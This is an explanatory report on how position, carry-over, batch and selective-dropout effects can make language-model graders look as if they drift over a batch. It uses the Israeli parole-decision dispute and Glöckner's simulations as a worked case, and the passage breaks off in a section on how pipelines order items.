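# Detecting position and sequence effects when language models grade many items in a row

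## How language models grade many items, and what can move a score

Language models now do much of the grading that people once did. Given instructions and a piece of work, such as a student's answer, a forum comment or another model's reply, the model writes a verdict, either a score or a decision to accept or reject. Researchers call a model prompted for this purpose a judge. Developers instead train a reward model to turn a response into a single number, which they use to choose the best of several outputs or to train another model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, covers both uses.

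Either kind of grader may have thousands of items to grade. An item's score should depend only on the item, but it may also depend on its position in the queue and on what came before it. When scores decline from the first item to the last, the cause may be the judge or the order in which somebody arranged the items, and a chart of the scores can look the same in both cases.

### Why people grade in batches

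A batch is a set of items that a judge grades in one shared context. The context is all the text available to the model as it writes: the instructions, the items, and what it has already written.

The main reason for batching is cost. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues point out in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) that coding 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls at one text and one variable per call, but only 4,000 with 25 texts and all four variables in each prompt. Sending the instructions once per prompt instead of once per text cuts the cost of tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) by more than 80%. In their tests on tweets already labelled by human coders, six of eight models stayed within two percentage points of their single-item accuracy in batches of up to 100. Anthropic's *Content moderation* guide for Claude users also recommends batching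 when moderation need not happen in real time, but warns that larger batches may slightly lower quality.

People also batch items to judge them by a common standard. A grant panel compares each proposal with the others, and Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, note that users often ask models to do the same. Some evidence suggests that batching improves judgments. On a task with six topic categories, Pipal and colleagues saw accuracy rise with batch size for several models, possibly because neighbouring tweets clarified the boundaries between categories. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models judged more reliably when they assessed several instances together. However, when *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) put several criteria, rather than several items, into one call, accuracy fell in seven of eight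 settings.

If the other items in a batch help set the common standard, changing them can change an item's grade. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the example of a correct short answer that a small open model marked correct when graded alone but only partly correct in two of three random batches. Average accuracy is a poor check for this effect, because a batch that raises one item's grade and lowers another's leaves the average about the same.

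### Three ways to lay out a run

In a fresh call, the judge gets the instructions and one item in a new context, with no other items or verdicts. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, and OpenAI's documentation likewise calls each text generation request "independent and stateless" unless the developer passes earlier turns along. The five-hundredth item therefore reaches the model exactly as the first one did. (There is a trap in the vocabulary here. What Anthropic's *Batch processing* page offers at half price is a service that takes many requests at once and handles each independently. Those are fresh calls, whatever the name suggests.)

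The second layout lists all the items in one prompt and then asks for all the verdicts. Anthropic's moderation guide uses this layout; it gives each message a numbered tag and asks for the numbers of the offending ones. In a typical language model, each new word can depend on everything before it. The whole list comes before the first verdict, so later items can influence the verdict on item 1.

Xie and Alanwar tested whether later items in a list affect the verdict on the first. They kept some items in place, including the first, and reshuffled most of the others. Everything that moved came after the first item, and no verdict preceded its own, yet 4.0% of decisions on first items changed, compared with 9.9–11.8% at the other fixed positions. Running identical prompts one at a time instead of together, which alters only rounding inside the computer, changed 0.5–2.1% of decisions. Later items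 therefore have a modest influence on the first verdict.

In a turn-by-turn layout, the judge grades items one at a time in a single conversation, receiving each item after it has answered the previous one. Temkit (2026) studies this layout in *AMEL* and says production systems often use it to save tokens. A later item cannot affect an earlier verdict, because the judge gives that verdict before seeing the later item. The first verdict is effectively the same as one from a fresh call with the same instructions.

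The table compares the layouts for 25 items of 100 tokens each, with 1,000 tokens of instructions. The token counts are calculated from these figures and exclude the verdicts.

| Layout | In the context at the first verdict | In the context at the twelfth verdict | Input tokens for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh calls | Item 1 | Item 12 | 27,500 |
| All items listed first | All 25 items | All 25 items and 11 verdicts | 3,500 |
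| Turn by turn | Item 1 | Items 1–12 and 11 verdicts | 57,500 |

The last figure is high because every turn of a conversation sends the history again, and OpenAI bills for all of it even when its own servers keep the record. Caching narrows the gaps and often makes fresh calls much cheaper than the uncached figures suggest, since a provider can store the instructions and charge a fraction of the normal price for rereading them. In Xie and Alanwar's comparison, a fresh call with caching costs *cS* + *L* per item, and a batch of *k* items without it costs *S*/*k* + *L*, where *S* is the number of tokens in the instructions, *L* is the number in an item, and *c* is the fraction of the normal price charged for cached tokens. At *c* = 0.1, roughly the most that large providers now charge, the example above comes to the equivalent of 200 full-price tokens per item for fresh calls and 140 for the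 list. At that rate, fresh calls are cheaper than batches of fewer than ten items. This comparison leaves out the output and the one-time cost of filling the cache, and it requires instructions long enough for the provider to cache.

### Nothing gets tired

A language model that grades more harshly over a long batch is not getting tired. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same from one item to the next, and grading uses nothing up. Fatigue is at least possible in principle for the parole judges in a much-disputed Israeli study, whose favourable rulings fell steeply within each session.

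Within a run, earlier items and verdicts influence later verdicts through the text in the context. If someone saves a conversation after 39 verdicts and submits it a week later with item 40 attached, the same model will give each possible verdict the same probability as it would have at the time, apart from rounding. Researchers can't restore a human grader's state of mind in this way.

Researchers can also edit the conversation history. Anthropic's interface lets developers write the model's earlier turns, so a transcript may contain verdicts that the model never gave. Xie and Alanwar did something similar with open models, stopping a generation just before a verdict. In some runs they swapped only the earlier verdicts, and in others only the items' texts. Both edits changed later decisions. A long context may well make a judge worse, but this is also an effect of the text and disappears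 with a new call.

Some reasoning models can carry their earlier reasoning into later turns, as OpenAI's documentation explains, so a log of visible verdicts may omit part of what influenced the next one. A provider can also replace the model behind a name without notice, a risk that Temkit raises about rerunning his own tests. That would change the grader itself over time and affect fresh calls as much as batches.

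### One equation

The possible influences fit into a sum. For item *v* at position *j* of batch *t*:

score = quality(*v*) + position(*j*) + carry-over(*t*, *j*) + batch(*t*) + noise

What matters is the letters in the brackets, since they show what each term may depend on.

A **position effect** depends only on an item's place in the sequence, so whichever item is seventh gains or loses the same amount regardless of the items around it. A **carry-over effect** comes from earlier items or verdicts, so its effect on the seventh item differs between batches that put different items before it. A carry-over effect can move a score away from the earlier verdicts, which is called contrast, or towards them, which is called assimilation. For example, contrast can make an essay look weaker after a run of high marks.

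A **first-item effect** is a position effect that changes only the first item's verdict. It is easy to confuse with carry-over because the first item has no predecessor. If having any history shifts every later verdict by the same amount, the first verdict will look different from the rest. A **batch effect** is a shift in strictness shared by all items in one batch. Noise is the remaining variation, including the randomness in how models usually choose their words.

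An **order confound** is a link between *v* and *j* that exists before grading starts, and it has no term of its own. For example, somebody may have sorted the essays by length, or the strongest applicants may have filed first. If quality falls along the batch, scores will fall too, even if the judge is perfectly steady.

Li and Ding model accept-or-reject verdicts by adding the terms on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1 and a plain sum might not. Their model has a quality for each item, a term for each of the last few verdicts, a random shift for each batch, and a term for the first place but no general position term beyond it. The same change in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. Subtracting 1 lowers a 50% chance of acceptance to 27%, but lowers a 95%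 chance only to about 87%. The chance of acceptance therefore changes most for borderline items, even if the judge treats every item alike.

The equation is a simplification, and it fits the listed layout less well than the conversation. In the listed layout, the model sees all the items before it grades any, so later items can affect an earlier item's score. This influence is neither a position effect nor carry-over as defined above, so it appears in the batch term if it shifts the whole batch together, and mostly as noise otherwise.

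These effects differ from the "position bias" that most papers on judges discuss, in which a judge comparing two answers side by side favours one because it comes first or second. *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking* (Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues, 2025) found that the direction of that bias changes from pair to pair, even within one dataset. The usual remedy, which *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends, is to run each comparison in both orders and declare a tie if the preference flips. Trying every order is infeasible for a batch of 25 items, which can be arranged in about 1.6 × 10²⁵ ways.

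### Why a falling plot does not identify the cause

Suppose an analyst averages the scores at each position over many batches and gets 7, 6.5, 6.25 and 6.125 for the first four positions. The judge seems to be getting harsher. The four invented runs below produce these averages.

| Cause | Average quality at positions 1–4 | Average amount the judge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Position effect | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0, −0.5, −0.75, −0.875, whatever came before |
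| Carry-over (assimilation) | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0, −0.5, −0.75, −0.875, because each score drops by half of the previous score's distance below 8 |
| Order confound | 7, 6.5, 6.25, 6.125 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Batch effect with unequal batch lengths | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0, −0.5, −0.75, −0.875, because lenient batches stop early |

An example helps explain the last row. Suppose that half of 210 batches are graded one point too leniently throughout and half one point too strictly, and that lenient verdicts come with longer comments, so those batches hit the output limit sooner. All 105 strict batches reach position 4, but only 35 of the 105 lenient ones reach position 2, 15 reach position 3 and 7 reach position 4. The average score falls because each later position includes fewer lenient batches, even though strictness never changes within a batch.

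More data will not separate the terms that make up an average score. Averaging over ten thousand batches removes the noise but leaves only one precise number at each position, the sum of several unknown terms. Averaging also discards the details that could separate them, such as which item stood where, which verdict preceded it and how long the batch ran.

Adding points back to late items corrects their scores if a position effect caused the drop. If an order confound caused it, the late items earned their lower scores, and the adjustment makes accurate scores wrong.

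## The parole study and the dispute over the order of cases

The best-known dispute over a falling plot concerns parole hearings in Israel. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) found that prisoners who appeared soon after a parole judge's meal break won far more often than those who appeared just before the next break. The researchers suspected that the judges' mental fatigue was the cause. A few months later, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that prisoners at the end of a session tended to have weaker cases. In this report's terms, they were proposing an order confound as the explanation instead of a position effect.

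### Fifty days of rulings

Danziger and colleagues collected 1,112 rulings that eight parole judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges sat on two boards that together handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Each board had a criminologist and a social worker as advisers. Most cases (78.2%) were requests for parole. In the rest, prisoners or parolees asked for a change in their terms, such as removing a tracking device. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each.

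A late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions. The parole judge chose when to take each break. The snack began between 9:49 and 10:27 and lasted from 6 to 106 minutes, and lunch began between 12:46 and 2:10. On average, the parole judge decided 7.8 cases before the snack and 11.4 between the snack and lunch.

About 65% of rulings at the start of a session favoured the prisoner. The share fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and jumped back to about 65% after the break. The plot omits the last 5% of the data from each session because few sessions ran that long. Over the whole data set, the parole judges rejected 64.2% of requests.

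Almost half of the rejections, 48.4%, were decisions to look at the case again later, on average after about a month. These count as rejections in the study because they left the prisoner's situation unchanged. That suits the study's theory, but it means that roughly 31% of all rulings were delays. An approval rate near zero at the end of a session therefore means that almost nobody got what they asked for that day, which is less drastic than almost everybody being turned down for good.

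The theory was that making repeated decisions tires people, and that tired people tend to choose whatever leaves things as they are. Earlier research had found that German car buyers accepted the manufacturer's default options more often later in a long series of choices. For a parole judge, the default is to deny parole. As evidence that denying parole is easier, the authors noted that favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, and that the written verdicts averaged 90 and 47 words respectively. Andreas Glöckner later used the same difference in duration to simulate a decline in favourable rulings without any fatigue.

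The researchers also tried to separate the effect of the number of decisions from that of elapsed time. Minutes elapsed in the session predicted refusals when they replaced position in the model, but when the model included both, only position predicted refusals. The researchers took this as a hint that making decisions, rather than the passage of time, leads judges to refuse more often. They acknowledged that it was only a hint, because the two measures had a correlation of 0.72.

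### What the regression found

To allow for differences between prisoners, Danziger and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which adds up influences on the log-odds scale. The model gave each parole judge a separate baseline and controlled for the severity of the offence, previous imprisonments, months served, whether a rehabilitation programme was waiting, ethnicity and sex. It also included a running count of the day's decisions, a term for the session, and nine terms for the first three cases in each session, one per case. The nine estimates from the basic version follow, with an asterisk on those significant at the 5% level.

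| Case within the session | Before the snack | Between snack and lunch | After lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.850* | 1.055* | 2.873* |
| Second | 1.366* | 0.259 | 0.888* |
| Third | 0.374 | 0.761* | −0.340 |

A coefficient of 1.055 multiplies the odds of success by almost three. The running count had a coefficient of −0.078, so each additional decision in the day lowered the odds by about 7.5%.

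The first case of a session clearly did well, but the rest of the table is less consistent than the authors' summary, in which the opening terms as a group confirm the pattern. When the authors also counted cases that ended without a decision, only three of the nine terms stayed significant at the 5% level: the second case of the day and the first case after each break. The estimate for the first case after lunch is by far the largest, but it rests on a short session, since the averages imply only three or four cases after lunch on a typical day.

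The coefficients also imply a gentler decline than the plot. Suppose a prisoner heard first in the second session has a 65% chance. If the same prisoner were heard ten places later, the log-odds would be lower by 1.055 for losing the opening position and by another 0.78 for the running count. The odds would drop from 1.86 to 0.30, or a chance of about 23%. The same calculation for the first session gives about 27%. Both falls are still very large for a prisoner whose file is unchanged.

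The authors also compared prisoners with similar records, grouping men who had a rehabilitation programme and no previous imprisonment by time served. Across these groups, the share who received favourable rulings ranged from 52% to 63% among the first three cases of a session and from 9% to 27% among the last three. For men with one previous imprisonment, the ranges were 33–50% and 10–21%. Some of these groups had fewer than 20 members.

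Parole judges might also have had a quota, approving freely until they reached the number they expected to approve that day and then refusing. The study tested this by including the share of favourable rulings so far that day as a predictor, which should have had a negative coefficient if judges were filling a quota. The coefficient was positive, at 0.937, meaning that judges were more likely to approve a case when they had approved a larger share of the day's earlier cases. This counts against a quota, but it leaves open whether earlier approvals encouraged later ones or some days simply had stronger cases.

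### Why the authors trusted the order

A regression can adjust only for variables in the data, so for all other factors Danziger and colleagues relied on their account of how the cases came to be ordered.

They wrote that, with rare exceptions, a prisoner's place in the order depended on when the prisoner's attorney arrived. The attorneys waited in a room from which they could not see the hearings and left by a different door, so they could not know how many cases had gone before or whether the judge had just eaten. In surveys, neither the attorneys nor the parole board members knew that position made a difference. The judge decided when to take a break but learned the details of each case only when the prisoner came in, and so could not time a break to suit the next case. The type of case just decided also did not predict whether a break would follow.

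The authors then plotted four features of the cases against position: gravity of the offence, previous imprisonments, months served and the availability of a rehabilitation programme. They found no sign of deliberate ordering. Prisoners with more previous imprisonments came slightly later in the day, but not later within a session, so this could not explain the recovery after each break. The check on rehabilitation programmes was weak because 98.3% of the prisoners had one.

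These arguments are good evidence that nobody deliberately manipulated the schedule, but the order of cases can be a confound without manipulation. If a clerk habitually leaves one kind of prisoner until last, the late cases will differ from the early ones even if nobody involved knows about position effects. The attorneys' arrival times also cannot determine the place of a prisoner who has no attorney, and none of the regressions in the paper's main table included a term for whether a prisoner had an attorney.

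### The critics' letter and the reply

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard addressed this gap in a letter to the same journal, *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011). They drew on 227 further decisions and on interviews with three attorneys, a parole judge and five employees of the prison service and the court administration. The interviewees said the order of cases was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and start on another prison after it. Within a session, prisoners without an attorney usually went last. An attorney with several clients on the list might also choose their order strategically.

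The critics applied the 2011 study's rules for classifying decisions and found that prisoners without an attorney made up about a third of all cases. These prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with an attorney.

Grouping by prison matters to the argument because it could explain why approvals recovered after each break. If unrepresented prisoners went last only once a day, approvals would decline only once a day. But if each session covers a different prison and hears its represented prisoners first, approvals would fall during each session and rise again after the break, even if the judge's standards never changed.

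The critics' own figures limit how deep that decline could be. Let *r* be the share of prisoners at some position who have an attorney, and suppose that nothing else about position matters. The expected approval rate there is

0.35*r* + 0.15(1 − *r*) = 0.15 + 0.20*r*

Since *r* lies between 0 and 1, the rate must stay between 15% and 35%. Even if every session opened with only represented prisoners and closed with only unrepresented ones, the rate would fall by just 20 percentage points. Representation alone cannot have produced the pattern Danziger and colleagues reported, in which the success rate started at almost twice that of the critics' represented prisoners and fell by about 65 points.

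This calculation applies the two success rates from 227 decisions to a different set of 1,112. The critics' figures imply an overall success rate of about 28%, compared with 36% in the original study. This difference is too small to make the simple version of the objection valid.

More seriously, the calculation treats all represented prisoners as equally strong candidates. If attorneys put their best clients first, the opening cases would succeed more than 35% of the time. Several kinds of sorting together could produce a much larger fall in the success rate than any one of them alone. The interviews give some reason to believe that such sorting happened, but they don't show how strong it was.

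The size of the effect counts against the fatigue theory too. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued in 2017 that the reported effect was impossibly large for a psychological influence of this kind.

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso replied to the letter in the same journal. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) cites the reply to support the view that the presence of a lawyer does not explain the link between position and ruling. It also cites the reply for the point that lawyers did not know how many cases preceded theirs and, according to the surveys, were unaware that position mattered. The argument about representation directly addresses the letter's main charge. What the lawyers knew is less relevant, because prisoners without a lawyer could still have gone last out of habit.

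### New data from the same boards

Meier and colleagues went back to the Israeli parole system to study whether early release makes prisoners more or less likely to return to prison. Prisoners who win parole differ from those who do not, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. But if position in the session affects the ruling and is otherwise arbitrary, it works like a lottery for early release. Their method therefore depends on the position effect being real. The data are new, but the team is not independent, because two of its four members, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, co-wrote the original study.

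They gathered 2,360 cases by hand from the files for 2005, 2006 and 2008. They removed 779 that the board had postponed for administrative reasons, 91 that the lawyer and the prosecution had settled beforehand, and 454 that were not new requests for parole, leaving 1,036. They also dropped prisoners with sentences of more than eight years and cases with missing or contradictory records, which left 804 rulings on 82 days. They still counted the removed cases when numbering positions, so the eighth case of a session stayed the eighth even if earlier cases had been removed.

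The chance of parole again fell within sessions, from about 60% to about 30%. In the main regression, each further place in the session lowered a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points (standard error 0.32), or about 14 points over ten places.

That is a clear decline, roughly half the size of the original one. Meier and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the 2011 plot left out the last 5% of cases. This explanation works only if approvals recovered among those cases. If approvals kept falling, leaving them out would have made the original decline look smaller. The treatment of postponements may better explain the difference. The 2011 study counted them as rejections, whereas the new one excluded administrative postponements from its main analysis. In the new data, postponements became more common later in the session, so counting them as rejections would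 make the raw decline steeper.

The new data partly support the critics' point about lawyers. Prisoners among the first three cases of a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those who came later. With other features controlled for, prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole, close to the 20-point gap in the letter. Lawyers therefore account for only about 3 points (0.17 × 18) of the difference between early and late cases.

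The authors tested the role of lawyers in three other ways. They reweighted the cases so that early and late prisoners had lawyers about equally often, analysed represented and unrepresented prisoners separately, and allowed for how many cases each lawyer handled. They concluded that neither the presence nor the experience of lawyers caused the decline.

Legal representation was the only one of the 12 features examined that clearly varied with a case's position. The others included sentence length, number of imprisonments, behaviour in prison, ethnicity and sex. Prisoners whose cases came late may have committed slightly less serious offences, which should have helped them.

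They also addressed the objection about prisons. Controlling for each prisoner's prison changed the estimates little. Comparing cases only within the same session also changed them little, although it made the results less precise. If a session contains cases from only one prison, as the critics' informants described, differences between prisons cannot cause a decline within that session, but they could still affect comparisons between sessions.

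Another check was weaker than it looks. The authors shuffled the position numbers among the cases 500 times and re-estimated the slope each time. The real slope was much larger than the shuffled ones typically were, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. But shuffling also breaks any link between position and the quality of the cases, so this test can't distinguish a position effect from an order confound.

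The remaining possible explanation is that cases were sorted by something the files do not record. The researchers had no transcripts of the hearings, and they name pending indictments and the experts' opinions of a prisoner as things that might have differed between early and late cases. They estimate that unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole decline.

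### What reoffending adds

The paper's main result gives some reason to keep considering the order confound. After controls, each later place in the order was associated with a 0.89 percentage point higher chance of returning to prison. Meier and colleagues attribute this to the rulings. On their account, later prisoners got parole less often and served more of their sentences, which made them more likely to return.

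If that is right, dividing the rise in reoffending by the fall in parole (0.89 by 1.38) implies that parole cuts the chance of returning to prison by 64 percentage points for prisoners whose ruling depended on their position. An ordinary comparison of released and unreleased prisoners, with the same controls, gave 12 points. The authors suggest that borderline prisoners may benefit most from early release. The 64-point estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 13 points to over 100, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

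The same results could arise if prisoners with worse prospects tended to appear later. They would win parole less often and reoffend more often even if neither the judge's fatigue nor an extra few months in prison had any effect. The controls make this explanation less likely, but the data on reoffending cannot rule it out, because the ruling itself may change whether a prisoner reoffends.

Researchers who study other professions have sometimes had better information about case order. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a 2021 paper on credit officers at a bank, responds to the same objection by citing the bank's electronic workflow system, which had no equivalent in the parole dispute. According to the bank, the system set the sequence of applications and the officers could not influence it. The paper also tests whether repayment varied with the time of the decision, which would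 suggest that riskier applications came at certain hours.

### Three accounts of one schedule

What the parole researchers had instead was testimony, and the testimony conflicts.

| Account | What set the order | Prisoners without a lawyer | What is known about breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danziger and colleagues | The arrival of each prisoner's attorney, with rare exceptions | Not explained by that rule | The parole judge chose the time without knowing the upcoming cases |
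| Weinshall-Margel and Shapard | Prison by prison, and by representation within a session | Usually last | The board tried to finish one prison's cases first |
| Meier and colleagues | Random assignment by the prison service, according to officials, with changes when vans or lawyers were late | No special place | The parole judge chose the time without knowing the upcoming cases |

Some of the disagreement could reflect real differences in how cases were ordered, since the critics looked at other decisions and practice may have varied between boards or changed over the years. But the 2011 and 2025 papers also differ, even though they share two authors and describe the same setting. The 2011 paper attributes the order to when the attorney arrived, and the 2025 paper attributes it to random assignment by officials.

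The lawyer figures help check these accounts. Under random assignment, lawyers should be about as common early in a session as late. The 17-point difference is more than four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. Perhaps the officials meant only that nobody ordered the cases deliberately. Late vans and traffic could change the order of a random list, but they would not obviously move unrepresented prisoners towards the end.

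A strict rule that sends unrepresented prisoners to the back fits the data no better. About 40% of the prisoners in the new data had a lawyer. In a session of ten cases, a strict rule would put the four represented prisoners first. All of the first three prisoners would have a lawyer, compared with one of the remaining seven, a difference of 86 percentage points. The data show a much weaker tendency in the direction the critics described.

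The accounts of the breaks are easier to reconcile. A parole judge can know that the last prisoner from one prison has just left without knowing the next prisoner's record, and the end of a prison's list would be a natural moment to stop. But judges had limited freedom to choose when to stop. In the original data, the snack break always began within the same 38-minute window, enough time for about six average cases.

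### Even a real position effect need not be depletion

Even if the whole remaining decline is a position effect, it does not follow that the parole judges were running out of mental energy. Danziger and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct measure of mental resources or mood, and that every break involved both rest and food, so they could not tell which might have helped.

According to Meier and colleagues, Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2017) built a mathematical model of the theory that tired parole judges default to the status quo, and compared its predictions with the original data. The model reproduced the main patterns, including the absence of a correlation between prisoners' characteristics and position. But it did not fit the finding that, at a given position, a judge who had granted parole to the previous prisoner was more likely to grant it to the next. The 2025 data show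 this pattern too.

This fits poorly with the depletion explanation. The 2011 authors reported that favourable rulings are harder, with longer hearings and longer written verdicts. If a hard decision leaves someone with less energy for the next, an approval should make another approval less likely. In the data, another approval is more likely after an approval.

The pattern could be assimilation, where one approval makes the next more likely. It could also come from the schedule. If prisoners from the same prison or with the same attorney appeared one after another, similar cases would be heard together and get similar rulings, even if no ruling influenced the next. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta could not test other psychological explanations, such as hunger, anger or a different kind of tiredness.

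### Where the dispute stands

Legal scholars still cite the 2011 study and the letter together. In a footnote, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites the study as evidence that favourable rulings become less common over a session, and the letter as a contrary source that attributes much of the pattern to the order of cases.

The decline is now fairly well established, since it appears in two sets of rulings from the same system. It is also fairly clear that legal representation varied with position and that its influence was too weak to cause the decline alone. The study's best-known figure, a fall from 65% to nearly zero, is a poor guide to how much position matters, because the newer data show a fall about half as large even before any correction for how the cases were sorted.

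Nobody yet knows how much of the smaller fall would remain if the order of cases were truly random. The checks on lawyers, prisons and recorded features all support a position effect. But they all use records of hearings whose order somebody else had set, and the people who might know how it was set gave different answers. No one in the dispute could arrange for the same prisoner to be heard early in one session and late in another.

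The effect also does not reliably run in the same direction in other courts. Meier and colleagues cite work by Plonsky and others on asylum judges, who decided up to five cases a day and were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants. If fatigue pushes decision-makers towards refusal, the later applicants should have been less likely to get asylum.

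## How a steady grader can appear to drift

The parole dispute was mostly about which prisoners came early and which came late. Some prisoners may also have been unable to come late, because the session would have ended first. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) simulated a parole judge who never tired or erred and who received cases in random order. Approvals still fell steeply within each session.

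The cause was selective dropout. The way sessions ended left cases of one kind missing from late positions. Batches graded by a language model can end in a similar way.

### A tireless parole judge with a time limit

Glöckner generated 10,000 cases in random order, of which about 36% deserved approval. Their durations varied around the original study's averages of 7.37 minutes for favourable rulings and 5.21 for unfavourable ones. The simulated parole judge had 60 minutes per session. If the next case would have run over, the judge ended the session and started the next one with that case.

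With 15 minutes left, almost any case fits, so about 36% of the cases heard at that point are favourable. With 5 minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases still fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. The favourable share of the cases that fit is then

0.36 × 0.12 / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

Later cases tend to have less time left in the session, so the approval rate falls from 36% towards zero. The parole judge only has to guess whether a case will take long, not how it will end. Glöckner suggests that the amount of paperwork, the kind of request or the attorney might give the judge a rough idea of the length.

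The first case of a session has the opposite bias. Usually it is a case that did not fit into the previous session, and long cases are less likely to fit. Over many sessions, the chance that a given kind of case crosses the limit is proportional to its frequency multiplied by its duration. This gives 0.36 × 7.37 = 2.65 for favourable cases and 0.64 × 5.21 = 3.33 for unfavourable ones, so about 44% of opening cases should be favourable. In Glöckner's simulation, about 45% were.

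The real sessions opened with an approval rate of 65%. For this mechanism to produce that rate, favourable rulings would have to take more than three times as long as unfavourable ones, but they took only 1.4 times as long. Glöckner acknowledges the gap and adds that the high approval rate at the start of each day is especially hard to explain, since the board was unlikely to postpone a case to another day and a different panel.

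The depth of the fall depends on how much durations vary. The real durations had a standard deviation of about five minutes for each kind of ruling. Glöckner used two minutes in the version above because a wider bell curve would have produced many negative durations. He also tried a skewed distribution (the Weibull) with a more realistic spread, and reports the same general pattern, but his settings imply a gentler fall. They put 38% of favourable cases and 55% of unfavourable ones under five minutes, so with five minutes left, 28% of the cases that fit would be favourable, rather than 13%. The expected share never drops below about 25%, however little time remains. With those settings, a rate near zero could arise only by chance, at positions that few sessions reach.

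### If the parole judge cannot see what is coming

Glöckner also simulated a parole judge who, as the original researchers described, knows nothing about the next case. The decline disappeared when this judge started every case and stopped after the one that crossed the time limit.

The apparent drift disappeared because the parole judge's decision to continue no longer depended on the next case. Whether a session reaches a ninth case depends on how long the first eight took, and when the order is random, those eight don't help predict the ninth. Long sessions contain more refusals because refusals are quick, but the next case is still favourable 36% of the time.

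A smaller decline, of roughly 15 percentage points, reappeared when Glöckner added two features of the original study. He set a weak correlation of 0.10 between successive rulings and omitted the last 5% of cases in each session. The decline had been about 45 points when the parole judge could foresee a case's length. The case that crosses the limit tends to be long and is therefore favourable more often than average, so omitting the last cases removes favourable rulings from late positions. This omission also steepened the decline in the version with foresight, and Glöckner advises against it in studies of position.

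Trimming would have distorted the original plot in the way Glöckner describes if the researchers removed each session's own final cases. If they left out only the highest position numbers, the curve would be shorter but otherwise unchanged. Their reason for trimming, that few sessions ran that long, fits the second method better.

Glöckner presents dropout as a partial explanation that accounts for between 15 and 45 points of the original fall. The decline of about 30 points in the newer parole data is within that range, but dropout would not explain why those sessions also opened at about 60%.

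### The same effect with a token limit

The stronger version of Glöckner's simulation applies to a program that fills batches, because the program can count the tokens in the next item exactly, whereas a parole judge may not be able to tell that a case will be long.

Suppose 40% of items are good and take 3,000 tokens each, while 60% are poor and take 1,000. The items arrive in random order. The program closes a batch when the next item would take the total above 6,000 tokens, sends that item elsewhere and starts the next batch with a new item. The judge accepts every good item and rejects every poor one.

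The first two items always fit, so 40% are good at both positions. What fits at position 3 depends on the first two:

- Two good items (16% of batches) use all 6,000 tokens, so nothing more fits.
- One good and one poor item (48%) use 4,000, so only a poor item fits.
- Two poor items (36%) use 2,000, so either kind fits.

A good item therefore reaches position 3 in 0.36 × 0.4 = 14.4% of batches, and a poor one in (0.48 + 0.36) × 0.6 = 50.4%. Good items make up 14.4 / 64.8, or 22%, of the items that reach position 3.

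Batches with three items have used either 5,000 tokens (43.2% of all batches) or 3,000 (21.6%), and only those that have used 3,000 have room for a good item. Position 4 therefore holds a good item in 0.216 × 0.4 = 8.6% of batches and a poor one in 0.648 × 0.6 = 38.9%, so 18% of the items at that position are good. Only batches that opened with four poor items reach position 5. They have 2,000 tokens left, which is too few for a good item, so 0% of the items at position 5 are good.

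| Position | Good items per 1,000 batches | Poor items per 1,000 batches | Share accepted | Share accepted if the item that did not fit opens the next batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 600 | 40% | 65% |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 144 | 504 | 22% | 16% |
| 4 | 86 | 389 | 18% | 14% |
| 5 | 0 | 78 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0 | 47 | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows what happens if the program does not send the rejected item elsewhere but uses it to open the next batch. Once a batch has used 4,000 or 5,000 tokens, only a good item is too long for it, so most of the items that close a batch are good. Position 1 is therefore about 67% good in the second batch and settles at about 65% in the long run. The acceptance rate then drops to zero within each batch and recovers at the start of the next, as in the parole plot, although every verdict is correct. (That both start at 65% is a coincidence.)

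Shuffling the items would not help, because they are already in random order. The decline would disappear if every batch held the same number of items. It would also disappear if the program closed each batch after the item that crossed the limit, for the same reason that it disappeared when Glöckner's parole judge had no foresight.

A limit on the length of the model's reply can also cause dropout. Unlike a parole judge, who has to finish a case once it has started, a model that reaches its output limit stops in the middle of a verdict. If the program discards the unfinished verdict, items that call for long comments will be missing from late positions more often than items that need short ones.

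Verdicts can also go missing because a program cannot read them. In Temkit's main experiment, 7.09% of replies contained no clear yes or no. The rate was 9.71% for fresh calls but 6.29% after a history of mostly "no" verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 22% because it often gave long conditional answers. A judge probably gives more of these answers to borderline items, so the remaining verdicts may underrepresent those items.

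### How pipelines put items in order

Selective dropout can distort a random order, but in many grading runs the order was not random to begin with. A program that reads files alphabetically may grade all the answers from one source or model before it starts on the next. A test set may begin with its easiest questions.

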